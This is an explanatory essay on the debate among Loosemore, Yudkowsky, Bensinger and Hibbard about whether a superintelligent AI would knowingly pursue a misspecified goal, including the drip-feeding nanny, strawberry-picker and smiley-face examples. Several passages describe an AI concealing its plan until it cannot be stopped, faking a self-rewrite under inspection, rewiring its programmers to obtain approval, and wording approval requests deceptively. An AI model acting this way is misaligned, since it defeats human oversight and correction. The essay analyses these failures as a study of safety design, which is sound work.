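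This leaves some room for a machine that changes its own goals for the better. But it doesn't help Loosemore much, because he expected the logical type of machine to redesign itself, and his description of that type includes an expected-utility function.

### What the machine would do with the knowledge

"Doesn't care" is an overstatement in one respect. The B001 machine has a practical interest in knowing that its makers meant B002, because people may be able to stop the drip. A threat to cut the power would matter to it for the same reason.

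Suppose that if the machine starts installing drips openly, people have a 50 per cent chance of shutting it down. The open approach is then worth 50 on B001, less than ordinary flourishing. But the machine could keep its plan quiet and provide flourishing until nobody can stop it. If waiting gives the drip a 90 per cent chance of success, this approach is worth 90, even ignoring the points the machine collects in the meantime.

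A machine that had never noticed the mismatch would have no reason to expect resistance. It would start openly, expecting 100 and getting 50 on average. Noticing the mismatch was supposed to make the machine safe, but it makes the machine more dangerous by letting it avoid that mistake.

One comment under Bensinger's essay describes how this might happen. A flawed design can appear to work while the machine is less capable than people, who correct its apparent mistakes. Each correction gives the machine a reason to hide its real goal. For example, a machine that wants people to press its reward button might tell them that pressing the button is making it moral, as their theory predicts.

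This bears on an argument that Loosemore thought embarrassing for his opponents. He said that a nanny that ignores an inconvenient truth about the drip probably spent its "entire childhood" doing the same kind of thing, and so could hardly have become superintelligent. But the B001 machine could give its makers little to complain about during its childhood, because flourishing is the best it can do while it is too weak to get away with the drip. Loosemore's argument is stronger for the period when a machine might be clever enough to think of the drip but not clever enough to hide it. People who caught it then would have a chance to fix the code.

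The machine's makers might even be able to give it a reason to change its own goal. Suppose they can read its code and will switch it off unless it rewrites itself to pursue B002. Rewriting is then worth 60 and refusing is worth nothing. This doesn't contradict the proof by Everitt and colleagues, who assumed that what an agent observes next does not depend on how it has modified itself. They called this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. Programmers who inspect the code and act on what they find would violate the assumption.

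The machine would do better still by only pretending to rewrite itself, since it might then still get to use the drip. Even if the inspection would catch the pretense, the machine would have no reason to correct anything except the threat.

### Three ways to read the Doctrine

Three possible meanings of the Doctrine emerged from the discussion under *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* Defenders of the disaster stories deny one and accept versions of the other two.

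They deny that the machine thinks it is right. The wording of the 2015 post suggests that it does, and Furcas called that reading crazy. Loosemore conceded the point.

The defenders accept that the machine might know it is wrong by its makers' standards and carry on anyway. Bensinger's genie and the B001 machine both do this. Loosemore also settled on this reading, which is why he told Furcas that it was "nonsensical" to deny that anyone held the Doctrine.

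Loosemore explained the label by comparing the machine to a friend of his who had schizophrenia. When she was well, she knew that she found certain thoughts completely convincing during her illness, and that those thoughts were false. If he had called that state the "Doctrine That Paranoid Beliefs Are Justified", he wrote, he would have been baffled to hear someone object that she didn't subscribe to it. But the comparison fits a machine that believes it is right, as his friend did while she was ill. The machine that Furcas describes knows what its makers wanted even while it acts against them, and it does not believe they are mistaken.

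Loosemore did see that his opponents' machine was different. He wrote that it had no easy human counterpart except cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, so it was not clear that such a machine could work as a successful intelligence. People's indifference to what evolution selected them for may be a closer counterpart than he allowed. In another comment, he granted that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely" would produce the behaviour in the stories. He wasn't worried, because he thought a machine with one of these mechanisms would behave too erratically to ever learn enough to outsmart anyone. That is a much weaker claim than that the machine is logically impossible.

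The defenders also accept something narrower than Loosemore's definition, in which the evidence counts against the plan when judged by the machine's own goal statement. In the example, the evidence counts against the drip only on B002.

A commenter suggested a third possible meaning, that Loosemore was really describing "value infallibility". On this reading, the machine can treat its logic and its factual beliefs as fallible, but nothing it learns could count as evidence that it was mistaken about its goal. Any uncertainty about the goal has to be part of the goal from the start.

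The commenter gave two examples. The first was a nanny whose goal is a certain pattern of brain chemistry, so remarks about true happiness or human rights are irrelevant to it. The second was an AI that does whatever its programmers tell it will make people happy. This AI can discover that it misunderstood its programmers and change course, but no argument will persuade it to listen to the whole of humanity instead. Similarly, the intent machine can doubt that its makers meant B002, but not that it should do what they meant.

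Defenders accept this reading as a description of the machines they have in mind, though "infallibility" is an odd word for it. The machine has no standard for judging its goal other than the goal itself, so it doesn't believe that the goal is correct.

Someone else in the discussion objected that this depends on how the machine is built. The commenter replied that programs execute their code, so if a machine can change what it values, the process by which it does so is its real, fixed value. The objector thought this stretched the word "value" too far, since a program that crashes is also executing its code, and nobody concludes that crashing was its goal. The objection is a good one, because every program has some underlying process, but that doesn't mean every program has a goal it will protect. A machine without such a goal isn't necessarily safe, though, and the commenter had already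 pointed out that nobody could be confident what a machine able to rewrite itself completely would do.

Loosemore himself answered by questioning the line between terminal and instrumental goals. Everyone agrees that a machine will revise an instrumental goal when the evidence shows it isn't working. So if a terminal goal of friendliness causes trouble, he argued, making friendliness an instrumental goal instead would be a trivial fix. When someone asked what terminal goal friendliness would then serve, he suggested a long, "vague and generous" statement that summarized friendliness and warned against going to extremes. The questioner remarked that this was close to telling the machine to "do it right".

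Loosemore said that he didn't think goals expressed as sentences worked anyway. He preferred to give the terminal goal no special status and to surround the machine's decisions with "massive contextual constraints". The other person replied that such constraints would arguably be a kind of negative goal. A rule against doing things that people violently object to would stop the drip, whatever the drip scored on B001. But the rule would work because someone had made the machine's actions depend on people's objections, and Bensinger and Furcas thought the machine's makers could not leave that step to the machine.

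## The strawberry picker and two kinds of mistake

One reader of the 2015 post thought "logical infallibility" was just the wrong name for rigid goals. Loosemore answered that he was asking about a machine that knows its goals are rigid and can see what they are about to make it do, not about rigidity itself. He made up a gardening robot as an example.

Loosemore imagined a superintelligent robot whose goal is to go out to the garden and pick some strawberries. Its planning mechanism concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The robot has background knowledge about everything in the world, including strawberries. It predicts that only smears of charcoal will reach the kitchen, and it can hear the people there protesting. Loosemore allowed that such a machine might go into a safe mode, but asked the reader to suppose that this one has none. The robot goes ahead with the flamethrower.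 It understands its own design, so it knows that its programming is lousy and that it will follow the programming anyway.

Loosemore said that the robot has an implicit belief that its planning engine is always right, because it acts as though it believes this.

### What the robot is trying to achieve

The example leaves out what counts as success. "Pick some strawberries" could describe at least two different goals, and what is wrong with the flamethrower depends on which one the robot has.

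Suppose the goal code rewards edible strawberries in the kitchen. The robot expects its plan to turn them into charcoal, so it expects the plan to fail. This is a derivation error, a mistake in getting from a goal to a plan. The robot has a reason to stop even if it doesn't care about the cooks, because it can treat their shouting, like a smell of burning, as a sign that the strawberries are about to be ruined.

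Now suppose the goal code rewards only the separation of strawberries from plants. The flamethrower separates them, so the plan succeeds. The robot can believe everything the cooks say about charcoal and still find no fault in the plan, because the goal code gives no points for edible fruit. This is a specification error, a mistake in the goal itself, made by whoever wrote it.

Some invented numbers show how two robots with the same beliefs can make different choices. Suppose success is worth 10 points and failure nothing. Picking by hand has a 90 per cent chance of detaching the strawberries and getting them to the kitchen in good condition. The flamethrower has a 99 per cent chance of detaching them but only a 1 per cent chance of leaving any edible. A robot that wants edible fruit scores picking by hand at 9 and the flamethrower at 0.1, while a robot that wants detached fruit scores them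 at 9 and 9.9. If the protests convince both robots that nothing edible will survive the flamethrower, its score falls from 0.1 to zero for the first robot and stays at 9.9 for the second.

Loosemore's robot fits neither description well. It is certain that it must use the flamethrower, yet it foresees a result that seems to defeat the purpose. An expected-utility maximizer that wanted edible fruit could not be in this state, because it chooses actions by comparing the results it foresees. The robot would need a planner that ignores its own forecasts. Loosemore is right that such a machine is badly broken. He gave another example of the same fault, in which a machine means to reply to a move in a postal chess game but takes the baby out to the compost heap. He wrote that a machine prone to such errors could not "impose its will on a paper bag", let alone exterminate humanity.

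This is a good argument against a machine that constantly makes derivation errors, since it would fail at everything it tried, including getting a flamethrower. But it doesn't apply to a machine with a specification error. A reader of Loosemore's essay pointed out that if only the top-level goal is wrong, and the rest of the system is highly optimized for achieving it, the system won't fail along the way. Unlike most other reasoning errors, a wrong top-level goal would not stop the machine from taking over the world.

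Specification errors already happen in ordinary software. A commenter with long experience of numerical optimization, the use of computers to find the best solution to a mathematical problem, recalled that George Dantzig, a founder of the field, once tried to compute an ideal weight-loss diet. The resulting diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. The commenter could easily imagine writing down a complicated problem and getting back an answer "insane for reality but perfect for the problem as I expressed it". Dantzig's wife, Anne, could laugh off the vinegar, but the commenter worried about computers that act on such answers before anyone can notice the mistake.

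### Loosemore's standard for a wrong plan

The same commenter answered the strawberry example directly. Even a goal of separating the fruit from the plants and putting it in the kitchen would not explain why a flamethrower is better than picking, the commenter complained, whereas the nanny is at least obviously maximizing its stated goal. (In the figures above the flamethrower wins only because it is more thorough, a reason that Loosemore's story doesn't supply.)

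The commenter then imagined the chef shouting that he should have been more specific. A robot built to execute tasks would understand that the chef had made a terrible mistake, but would still carry out the task. A robot built to find out what the chef wants and then do it would treat the mistake as useful information. Even without the shouting, either robot could guess that strawberries in a kitchen should be fresh, but someone has to build the robot to plan according to that guess. The commenter said that anyone who calls the plan wrong needs a standard to judge it by, and that the plan might not be wrong by the standard of completing the task.

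Loosemore admitted that he had wanted only a "quick and dirty" example. He didn't think its details mattered, because the drip and the flamethrower both stand for any plan that a machine reaches by some twisted rationale. He also said that his paper had, since its first draft, included a standard for judging the plan wrong. By that standard, the plan is wrong because it conflicts with everything the machine knows about the terms in its goal statement, and because a group of people are screaming that it conflicts with their understanding too. He thought completing the task was a tiny consideration beside this evidence, and called it a "joker" that his opponents had pulled from their sleeves to beat every other card.

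Loosemore's standard would stop both robots if they used it. But the detaching robot does not use it. Its goal code rewards only completing the task, so it needs no joker to treat task completion as decisive. To make the robot stop, its builders would have to add Loosemore's standard to the code that chooses its actions. Loosemore could fairly reply that competent builders would do this, and he often reminded readers that the stories assume the builders did their best. But that reply is about what people would build, and it does not show the contradiction he set out to find in the machine.

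The standard is also harder to state than he suggested. Another reader asked what was logically wrong with getting strawberries off a plant by burning them. In this reader's view, a machine has no reason to act on facts about how strawberries are normally used unless someone gives it one. The reader then asked how a machine that did act on such facts would respond to a request for help with ageing. It might decide that immortality contradicts everything it knows about death, and refuse.

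New and useful plans often clash with what people know about a subject. A machine that rejected every such plan would be of little use to science or medicine. Loosemore could sensibly say that the cure for ageing differs from the flamethrower because people would welcome the cure. But that test relies on what people want, not on whether a plan fits what the machine knows about the subject.

### The exchange with misterbailey

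Loosemore had written in the 2015 essay that the drip plan was "clearly a result of a programming error". In the same sentence he asked how a superintelligent machine could ignore "a gigantic inconsistency in its reasoning". A reader posting as misterbailey objected that a programming error is not the same as an inconsistency in reasoning. Misterbailey invited Loosemore to deny that this was a mistake, explain the misunderstanding if misterbailey had misread him, restate the claim, or say that the argument didn't need it.

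Loosemore replied that the reader had misunderstood. The programming error was not itself the inconsistency, he said, but gave the machine two imperatives that conflict:

1. Conclusions produced by my reasoning engine are always correct.
2. Reasoning engines like mine sometimes come to incorrect conclusions because of a failure in their design.

He shortened these to "My reasoning engine is infallible" and "My reasoning engine is fallible", and said that two of the machine's core beliefs flatly contradicted each other.

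They do contradict each other if the machine believes both. But the detaching robot need not believe the statement about infallibility. Its programmers made an error when they wrote its goal, and it can reason from that goal to the flamethrower without inconsistency. So misterbailey's distinction still holds despite the reply. Loosemore inferred the belief in infallibility from the machine's conduct, arguing that because it goes ahead, it must at some level take its conclusions to be correct.

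But an AI does not need certainty to go ahead with a plan. In a second message, misterbailey agreed for the sake of argument that no intelligent AI would believe the doctrine, but said the disaster stories did not depend on it. An AI might recognize that any of its conclusions could be wrong, but, misterbailey asked, "Does this mean it won't act?"

The commenter who had mentioned Dantzig's diet gave a fuller answer. Any system that acts has to follow a rule like "I did the best I could have, knowing what I did then." It knows that it will eventually make mistakes, but it can calculate that, even allowing for them, trying something is better than doing nothing. A machine that is 99 per cent sure of each of a thousand conclusions should expect about ten of them to be false. It can't avoid acting on those ten, because it doesn't know which they are.

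A machine that knows it is fallible will also ask for advice when the benefit outweighs the trouble of asking. Suppose the edible-fruit robot could ask a cook which strawberries are ripe, and the answer would raise its chance of success from 90 to 98 per cent, a gain worth 0.8 points. The robot should ask if the lost time would take away half a point, but not if it would take away a full point. The detaching robot would make the same kind of calculation. It might well ask for advice about the flamethrower's range, since it too can be wrong about how to detach strawberries, but knowing that it makes mistakes gives it no reason to ask whether anyone wants them detached this way.

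Loosemore's best response is that he meant far stronger evidence than small, general doubts. He told misterbailey that the machines in the stories act despite massive feedback from everyone on the planet. If that feedback shows that the plan will fail by the machine's own standard, the plan is no longer its best estimate, and the fact that every agent has to act under uncertainty doesn't justify going ahead. This argument rules out the edible-fruit robot with a flamethrower, but not the detaching robot.

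misterbailey then suggested two ways a machine might come to consult its programmers. They could make it ask permission for every movement, even turning an arm by half a degree, which misterbailey thought unrealistic. Or it could check with them when it saw a particular risk that a plan would leave them dissatisfied. Loosemore said the second was close to what he meant, but he corrected one detail. He said the machine would hesitate because of "the immediate fact that its proposed plan causes concern to people", and not exactly because it was fallible, which it knows all the time.

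This correction is a large concession. If the machine's knowledge of its fallibility does not stop it, then it stops because people are concerned, not because the two imperatives contradict each other.

### Which happiness the goal refers to

The nanny's case is harder than the robot's because the two sides can take the word "happiness" to mean different goals. If the goal refers to happiness in the ordinary sense, the protests count against the drip, and so do the thousand books describing happiness in all its forms that Loosemore wanted to include as evidence. Concluding from this evidence that happiness is a permanent supply of dopamine would be a very stupid derivation error.

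If the goal is a measure fixed in the code, like the pattern of brain activity discussed earlier, neither the protests nor the books count. One commenter could easily imagine builders choosing dopamine levels as the measure, since much research links dopamine to pleasure and some people would want the drip. The books would then be about a word that the goal code doesn't use, even if the programmers had written that word next to the measure.

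In another example from the discussion, a machine reads its own source code and finds that it is supposed to maximize a function called "programmersSatisfied". It works out that maximizing this function will not satisfy the programmers. Loosemore would expect it to notice that something had gone wrong. The commenter who invented the example thought the machine would more likely either ignore the name or take the function as the programmers' own account of what satisfies them, which would save it the work of finding out. If a programmer renamed the function "B001", as in the earlier example, the program would run exactly as before.

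The reader who had accused Loosemore of equivocating on "benevolence" suggested that he write his arguments without "good", "benevolent", "friendly", "wrong" and their synonyms, and see whether they still made sense. Removing "pick" in the same way resolves most of the strawberry picker puzzle, because someone then has to say whether the robot's goal is edible fruit or detached fruit.

Builders might try to secure the ordinary meaning of a goal by giving it to the machine in English. In the discussion under Bensinger's essay, one participant objected that the machine would then be maximizing its current opinion of what the English sentence meant, so it would have a motive to change its reading of "make everyone happy" to something easy to satisfy. Another answered that the machine would judge any such change by its current reading, and by that reading a deliberate misunderstanding would gain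 it nothing.

The answer is sound, and the tendency of machines to protect their goals, which usually counts against Loosemore, here supports his case. But a machine that protects its current reading of the goal will resist better readings as well as worse ones. Loosemore needs the goal to be what the sentence means, not the machine's current reading of it, so that the machine counts a better reading as progress towards its goal. Builders would have to get this distinction right in the code, because writing the goal in English does not ensure it.

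### What each side would have to show

Loosemore would have to show that builders who did their best would end up with a machine whose choices depend on the ordinary meaning of "happiness". One commenter argued that the danger is hard to see if the same software both understands human values and carries out plans, but that if different software does each job, the understanding may never affect the plans. A reader sympathetic to Loosemore argued that this separation needs explaining, because a system that constantly updates all its knowledge would notice a conflict between its plan and the ordinary meaning, and would act on it unless someone had deliberately isolated its goals. But even if a single undivided system notices the conflict, something has to make it change its plan to fit the word rather than just record that people use the word differently.

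His opponents would have to show that machines with a fixed measure are likely to be built and could become powerful. The commenter who wrote about Dantzig's diet pointed to software that designs radiation treatment from images of a tumour, with a doctor checking the result. If the software optimizes a slightly wrong function, patients do worse, however good it is at optimizing. But as the reader sympathetic to Loosemore replied, no such program can outsmart people, so the example provides little evidence about whether a superintelligence would have the same weakness. Neither side had a general-purpose machine to examine in 2015.

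Even if Loosemore could ensure that an AI gives every word in its goal its ordinary meaning, the goal could still be misspecified. A robot that understands "edible strawberries in the kitchen" perfectly might strip the neighbour's garden to get them, because the goal leaves out the neighbour. Similarly, people want many things besides happiness, as another critic of the 2015 post insisted, and a machine that understood the word "happiness" as well as anyone could still sacrifice the rest.

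The harm from such an omission depends on how the machine pursues its goal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a later essay, accepts that even small flaws can be a problem in a system that pursues long-term outcomes and optimizes for them extremely hard. But it argues that people don't need to build such systems and can instead aim for AI that follows instructions in safe ways, which has much more "error tolerance". If a robot fetches one bowl of strawberries and then stops, a slightly wrong idea of ripeness leads at worst to a bowl of bad strawberries. The flamethrower would still be a problem, since the robot could start a fire while fetching a single bowl, and the builders would have to make "safe" refer to what they mean by it.

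## The smiley-face maximizer with code that checks its plans

Builders who can't put into code what they mean by "safe" could have the machine ask them before it acts. Yudkowsky and Loosemore both thought this was a good idea, but they disagreed about whether it would work. They argued about it using the oldest example in the dispute, an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

### A goal made from a smile detector

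In a 2001 article that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard proposed training fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their "innate emotional values". The more intelligent machines would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when people were unhappy.

Yudkowsky's version of the machine looks only at faces. Programmers show examples to a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, until it can tell smiles from frowns. They then make its output the goal of a far more capable AI. While the AI is weak, it can raise its score only by getting people to smile, so the design seems to work. Once it can build things out of molecules, it can raise its score much more easily by making tiny pictures of smiling faces.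 Yudkowsky told the story again in his answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he stressed that the early smiles would look like experimental support for the method.

Hibbard's best-known objection was that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a face. This treats the AI as having a single faculty of recognition, but the design has a hard-wired network that is separate from everything else the AI learns about the world. The AI could know that a smiley is a speck of matter with nobody behind it, and the network would still give the smiley the maximum score.

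Hibbard had an answer to this as well. He expected the hard-wired recognition to be better than any person's, and he told Yudkowsky not to "assume such a poor implementation of my idea". (He added that he had moved beyond hard-wired recognition, and that Yudkowsky should criticize his newer work, including a paper from 2004.) But accuracy on ordinary faces may not be enough, because the AI searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network wrongly accepts only one non-face in a million. If the AI can choose among a trillion patterns of matter, the network will wrongly accept about a million of them, and the AI needs only the one that is easiest to make.

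Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), in passages that Loosemore quotes. He argued that even a million training examples may include no molecular smiley, so the simplest rule that fits them may not exclude every smiley the AI could engineer. He also argued that even a perfect detector would not help Hibbard, because an AI that accepted only real smiling human faces would fill the galaxy with as many of them as the available matter allowed.

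A commenter in a later discussion called the smiley story a strawman because it leaves out the voices and body language in Hibbard's proposal. The complaint is fair to Hibbard, since a picture doesn't speak. But a lifelike doll could speak, and Yudkowsky used mannequins as his example when he first attacked the proposal in 2003.

On the mailing lists in 2006, Yudkowsky and Hibbard had also argued about what such examples can prove. Yudkowsky maintained that the problem applied generally to learning from labelled examples and from reinforcement, and that Hibbard could always appeal to some "different algorithm" that somehow escaped it. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had shown no general problem, only primitive systems that "fail trivially". An example probably could not have settled this, because a critic can always answer that competent people would have fixed whatever flaw made the design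 fail on paper.

### No ghost in the machine

By 2011 Yudkowsky thought people like Hibbard found the story incredible because they were picturing a ghost in the machine, an agent with its own good sense that reads over its code and reinterprets it kindly wherever the programmer made a mistake. He thought even competent programmers did this when they talked about AI.

An anecdote about a beginning programmer shows the same mistake on a small scale. The beginner's program reads in the numbers and prices of some apples and carrots, but the lines that print the totals come before the lines that compute them. When someone points out that a program can't print correct results before it has computed them, the beginner answers that the right solution is logical and the computer should put the instructions in order. A computer could do that only if somebody had written a program for reordering instructions.

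Loosemore replied that the AI doesn't need a ghost to check its code, because another part of its programming, which he called the checking code, could compare the code that motivates the AI with what the programmers said they intended. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had suggested this himself and called it "an extremely good idea".

So far the two sides agree. A commenter who rejected Loosemore's charge of infallibility explained that once builders add a double check, it becomes part of the system, and the system's decisions are still final because nothing outside it will review them. The ghost argument is therefore compatible with checking code, and implies only that the check will do what the builders wrote, which may not be what they wanted.

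Loosemore gives his checking code two different jobs without noting the change. In his definition, it compares the goal code with a stated intention. In his example, it makes the AI stop and ask the programmers whether a universe of smiley shapes is what they meant by human happiness. The comparison requires the intention in a form that code can work with, and writing that down was the original difficulty. Asking is more promising because it requires only programmers who can answer.

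### Approval as a score and approval as a condition

Yudkowsky was enthusiastic, but he warned that if the AI's preferences include "maximize the satisfaction of the programmers with the code", rewiring the programmers' brains with nanotechnology might satisfy that preference better than any change to the code.

Loosemore retold the warning as the AI's train of thought. The AI decides to put a smiley shape into every molecule. The checking code interrupts, the AI asks the programmers, and they say no. It then considers abducting them, rewiring their brains so they say yes, and asking again, and it likes this plan. Loosemore found it odd that an AI that has to check with the programmers before it acts would rewire them without first asking about that. He took Yudkowsky's answer to be that breaking the directive was more efficient, and he wondered whether efficiency excuses an AI from all its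 constraints. He saw the same assumption in Omohundro's claim that an AI will feel compelled to take any more efficient route to its objectives.

The two of them were describing different programs. To see how much the programs differ, suppose the AI gets points for smiles and another 1,000 points if the programmers say yes when it asks them.

| Plan | Smile points | Programmers' answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
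| Cheer people up in ordinary ways | 60 | Yes | 1,060 |
| Tile the galaxy over their objections | 900 | No | 900 |
| Rewire the programmers, ask them, then tile | 890 | Yes | 1,890 |

An AI that maximizes the total will rewire the programmers. Making approval worth more wouldn't prevent this, because rewiring and ordinary cheerfulness both end in a yes and so both earn the bonus. Rewiring stays 830 points ahead whether the bonus is a thousand points or a million, and a larger bonus only gives the AI a stronger reason to get a yes somehow.

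In this version the AI breaks no directive, because its builders gave it points for approval and it obtains approval. Satisfying the check is one of the goals it pursues efficiently, so efficiency hasn't overridden the check.

Now suppose the builders make approval a condition instead. The AI has to

choose the plan *a* with the highest S(*a*), among plans for which C(*a*) = 1

where S(*a*) is the number of smile points and C(*a*) is 1 if the programmers say yes to the whole plan before any part of it begins, and 0 otherwise. Rewiring is a step in the third plan, so the AI has to ask about it while the programmers still have the brains they started with. They refuse. C is then 0, the 890 points count for nothing, and the AI is left cheering people up in ordinary ways.

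Loosemore's objection is correct about this second program but doesn't apply to the first, which is the one Yudkowsky wrote about. Yudkowsky's sentence concerns "a property of the AI's preferences" and uses the verb "maximize". Loosemore attributed to him a directive to ask first, when he had described a quantity to increase. Still, Yudkowsky's example counts against only one way of writing a check, and a reader could easily conclude that it rules out checks in general. One commenter, arguing with Loosemore about something else, said that safety features are pointless unless they override the machine's ostensible purpose, and that "even the humble off switch works that way", which is the reason to prefer writing the check as a condition.

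### What the programmers would have to write

The score takes very little code. The programmers have to choose a measure of their own satisfaction, such as a button press, a phrase or a brain state, and assign points to it. The AI can act directly on any such measure, so the measure has the same weakness as the smile detector.

Yudkowsky's second remark was that people can try to write an instruction to "Do What I Mean" and get that code wrong as well. This remark does apply to the condition, which needs much more code than the formula suggests.

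The condition depends on what counts as a plan. An AI could break the rewiring into pieces, such as ordering laboratory equipment and booking the programmers a medical examination, and get approval for each. The condition works only if the AI has to submit the whole plan, including what the pieces are for. The other extreme is the proposal that misterbailey found unrealistic, in which the AI asks permission for every small movement of an arm. The programmers would have to write code that draws a line somewhere between the two, for actions that nobody has thought of yet.

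They would also have to decide what the AI shows them. The commenter who described double checks as part of the system asked what a sanity check would examine. If it covers raw actions, it may show only that the AI is opening a network connection and sending encrypted files, and nobody can judge a plan from that. If it covers the results that the AI predicts, somebody has to work out how the AI stores its predictions and what sort of world a string of ones and zeros describes.

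Asking for approval is also an action, so unless the code prevents it, the AI will choose its wording to maximize smile points. Suppose a full description of the tiling plan has no chance of approval, while "a programme to increase the amount of smiling in the galaxy" has a 70 per cent chance. The vague wording yields 0.7 × 900 = 630 points on average, against 60 for the honest alternative. An AI that used the vague wording would meet the condition as written. To rule this out, the programmers would have to require that they understand what they are agreeing to, and define understanding in a way that the AI couldn't satisfy just by being persuasive.

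Finally, the condition has to cover changes to itself, or the AI could begin by deleting it.

All this is a lot to get right, but it is much less than a complete account of human happiness. The programmers only have to recognize that a galaxy of smileys is wrong when they see it, without having to describe why. The remaining weakness is that the AI asks only because the condition makes it ask. Unlike a robot that was unsure of its own objective, it has no use for the answer. With smiles as its only goal, it would have a reason to find any gap the programmers had left.

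### The Regret Button

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* had described a check that fails. The user of a device called the Outcome Pump is in a wheelchair and wants to get their elderly mother out of a burning building. The pump doesn't take requests in English, so the user holds up a photograph of her and gives higher scores to futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. The user reaches for the Regret Button, which would give this future a huge penalty, but a beam falls before the user can press it.

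A stricter rule would have failed as well as this score version of the check. If the makers had banned every future in which anybody presses the button, the beam would still have fallen, because a user killed by the beam can't press the button. Replacing a penalty with an absolute condition doesn't help when the condition is about the wrong thing.

The button treats silence as consent, and it comes into play only after the damage. Loosemore's check would require somebody to say yes beforehand. A dead user can't do that, and a living one who heard the plan would have refused to blow up the building. (The pump couldn't use such a check, since it has no plan to show anyone. It only sorts futures.)

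The essay contains a good argument for asking people about a plan, though Yudkowsky didn't use it that way. He wrote that "Get my mother out of the building" sounds safer than it is because people never consider the plans they would find horrible. They would reject those plans at once if they saw them, but they couldn't list them all in advance. When the user in the essay rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A more careful wish would also rule out crumbling walls and a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire, but the list would still have no natural end.

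Yudkowsky concluded that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality", and that a safe genie would have to share all of its user's standards of judgment. In a note added in May 2024, he insisted that the essay was about how much information people would have to get into the AI's values, not about what an AI would fail to understand. Having the AI ask its programmers before it acts reduces that amount if the check works, because they can apply their morality without writing it down.

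Having programmers check the AI's plans doesn't eliminate the risk, because people can veto only what they can foresee. Yudkowsky compared a user facing a more intelligent genie to a chimpanzee, who would never think of a nuclear weapon. Programmers who approved a plan they could not have thought of would be approving only the AI's own description of it.

### Thousands of weak constraints

Loosemore preferred a different design to a maximizer with an added check. He called it a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, and it uses weak constraints throughout. Its basic elements need not stand for anything in particular. Each element keeps changing its state to fit as well as it can with the elements it is connected to, and the system settles into a pattern that satisfies as many of these constraints as possible. He took the idea from the connectionist research of James McClelland, David Rumelhart and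 Geoffrey Hinton in the 1980s, and he believed that human minds work this way.

The same process would govern the system's motives. The system would have no terminal goal, and explicit utility calculations would not play a central role. Loosemore wanted to avoid any "single-point-of-failure" in how the system stores its motives.

A points total roughly illustrates the advantage, although his system would not work by adding up points. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary constraints worth a point each and one for smiles worth 50. Tiling the galaxy gets all 50 smile points but violates 900 of the other constraints, for a total of −850. Cheering people up gets 25 smile points and violates 100 constraints, for −75. If somebody mistakenly makes the smile constraint worth 500 points instead of 50, tiling rises to −400 and cheering people up to 150, so tiling still loses. A system that maximized smiles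 alone would have no other constraints to offset the mistake.

In the comments under his 2015 post, Loosemore turned this into a challenge. He said all the disaster scenarios rely on an AI that can't apply a massive array of contextual constraints to its plans. If builders made such an array the norm, he argued, his opponents would have to find a failure that could get through it, and one commenter offered four.

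| Proposed failure | Loosemore's answer |
|---|---|
| The AI does nothing, because no plan satisfies every constraint. | Weak constraints never all have to hold at once. |
| It weighs the constraints wrongly and sterilizes everyone, to satisfy people who believe in voluntary human extinction. | Thousands of constraints would have to fail together and independently. |
| It weighs them "correctly" and sterilizes people with low intelligence or genetic abnormalities, which turns out to mean everybody. | The constraints about the ethics of forced sterilization have vanished without explanation. |
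| It weighs them "correctly" and puts people with minority ethical views into machines that rewrite their minds. | This is the same failure with a different list of missing constraints. |

The answer to the first failure is right. The answers to the last two are weaker, because the commenter had not said that the ethical constraints were missing, only that other constraints had outweighed them, as can happen to any weak constraint. The commenter had also picked conclusions that people, some of them very intelligent, have reached. This matters because Loosemore's evidence for the design was that about seven billion examples of it already exist, namely people, and although people don't tile galaxies, some have favoured forced sterilization.

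The second answer depends on the word "independently". Suppose each of the 1,000 constraints has a one in ten chance of being badly wrong. If the faults are independent, about 100 constraints will be wrong, and the chance of more than half being wrong is negligible. But if the system learned all of its constraints from the same material, one fault in that material could make most of them wrong. If the chance of such a fault is 1 per cent, the chance of losing the whole defence is also 1 per cent, however many constraints there are.

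Loosemore thought neural networks had already solved the problem of finding the right weights. The commenter replied that they had solved it only for well-understood tasks with comprehensive sets of examples. Loosemore compared the system to a mind looking at a scene, which combines a thousand clues into a consistent view of what is there and notices any strong mismatch very quickly. The commenter objected that there is a right answer about what a scene contains, whereas people disagree about how they should live, and asked what Loosemore was training the system to do. Someone else pointed out that the objection confuses two meanings of "friendly". People live alongside institutions that are unfriendly to them in some respect, so an AI might fail to please everyone and still be safe.

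The smile detector also poses a problem for Loosemore, because it is a neural network and so belongs to the same family as his own design. No single connection decides what counts as a smile. Its many soft constraints fail because they all concern how a face looks, not whether a person is there. He allowed for the detector by classifying the smiley AI as a logical system with a neural network attached to its core. The protection in his own design must then come from how much its constraints cover, and somebody has to ensure that they cover enough.

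Loosemore's two remedies also conflict. A programmer's "no" that counts as one weak constraint among thousands can be outweighed by the rest. If it can't be outweighed, it is a strict rule, and the system again depends on a single component. He wanted his weak-constraint system to keep the checking code in the most secure place possible, so he seems to have wanted the strict rule. That is probably safer, but someone still has to write everything the condition requires.

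### Designers who did their best

Hibbard had told Yudkowsky not to assume a poor implementation, and Loosemore made this into a rule for the whole debate. He said that since the scenarios involve designers who did their best, anyone using them must also assume that the designers made any "no-brainer" change that would prevent a failure. He called it a bait-and-switch to object that the designers might not make such a change.

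This rule excludes the smiley AI without a check, because having it ask the programmers first is a very obvious fix. It also excludes the AI that treats their approval as points to collect, because Yudkowsky has published the reason this fails.

One of Loosemore's critics answered that the scenarios were only illustrations. Designers can probably guard against any particular failure once somebody has described it, but the critic argued that there are a great many failures, some of them obvious only in hindsight, and that people can't find them all by imagining exotic disasters. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky called the problem solvable, "but not simply or trivially so", and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and build on them.

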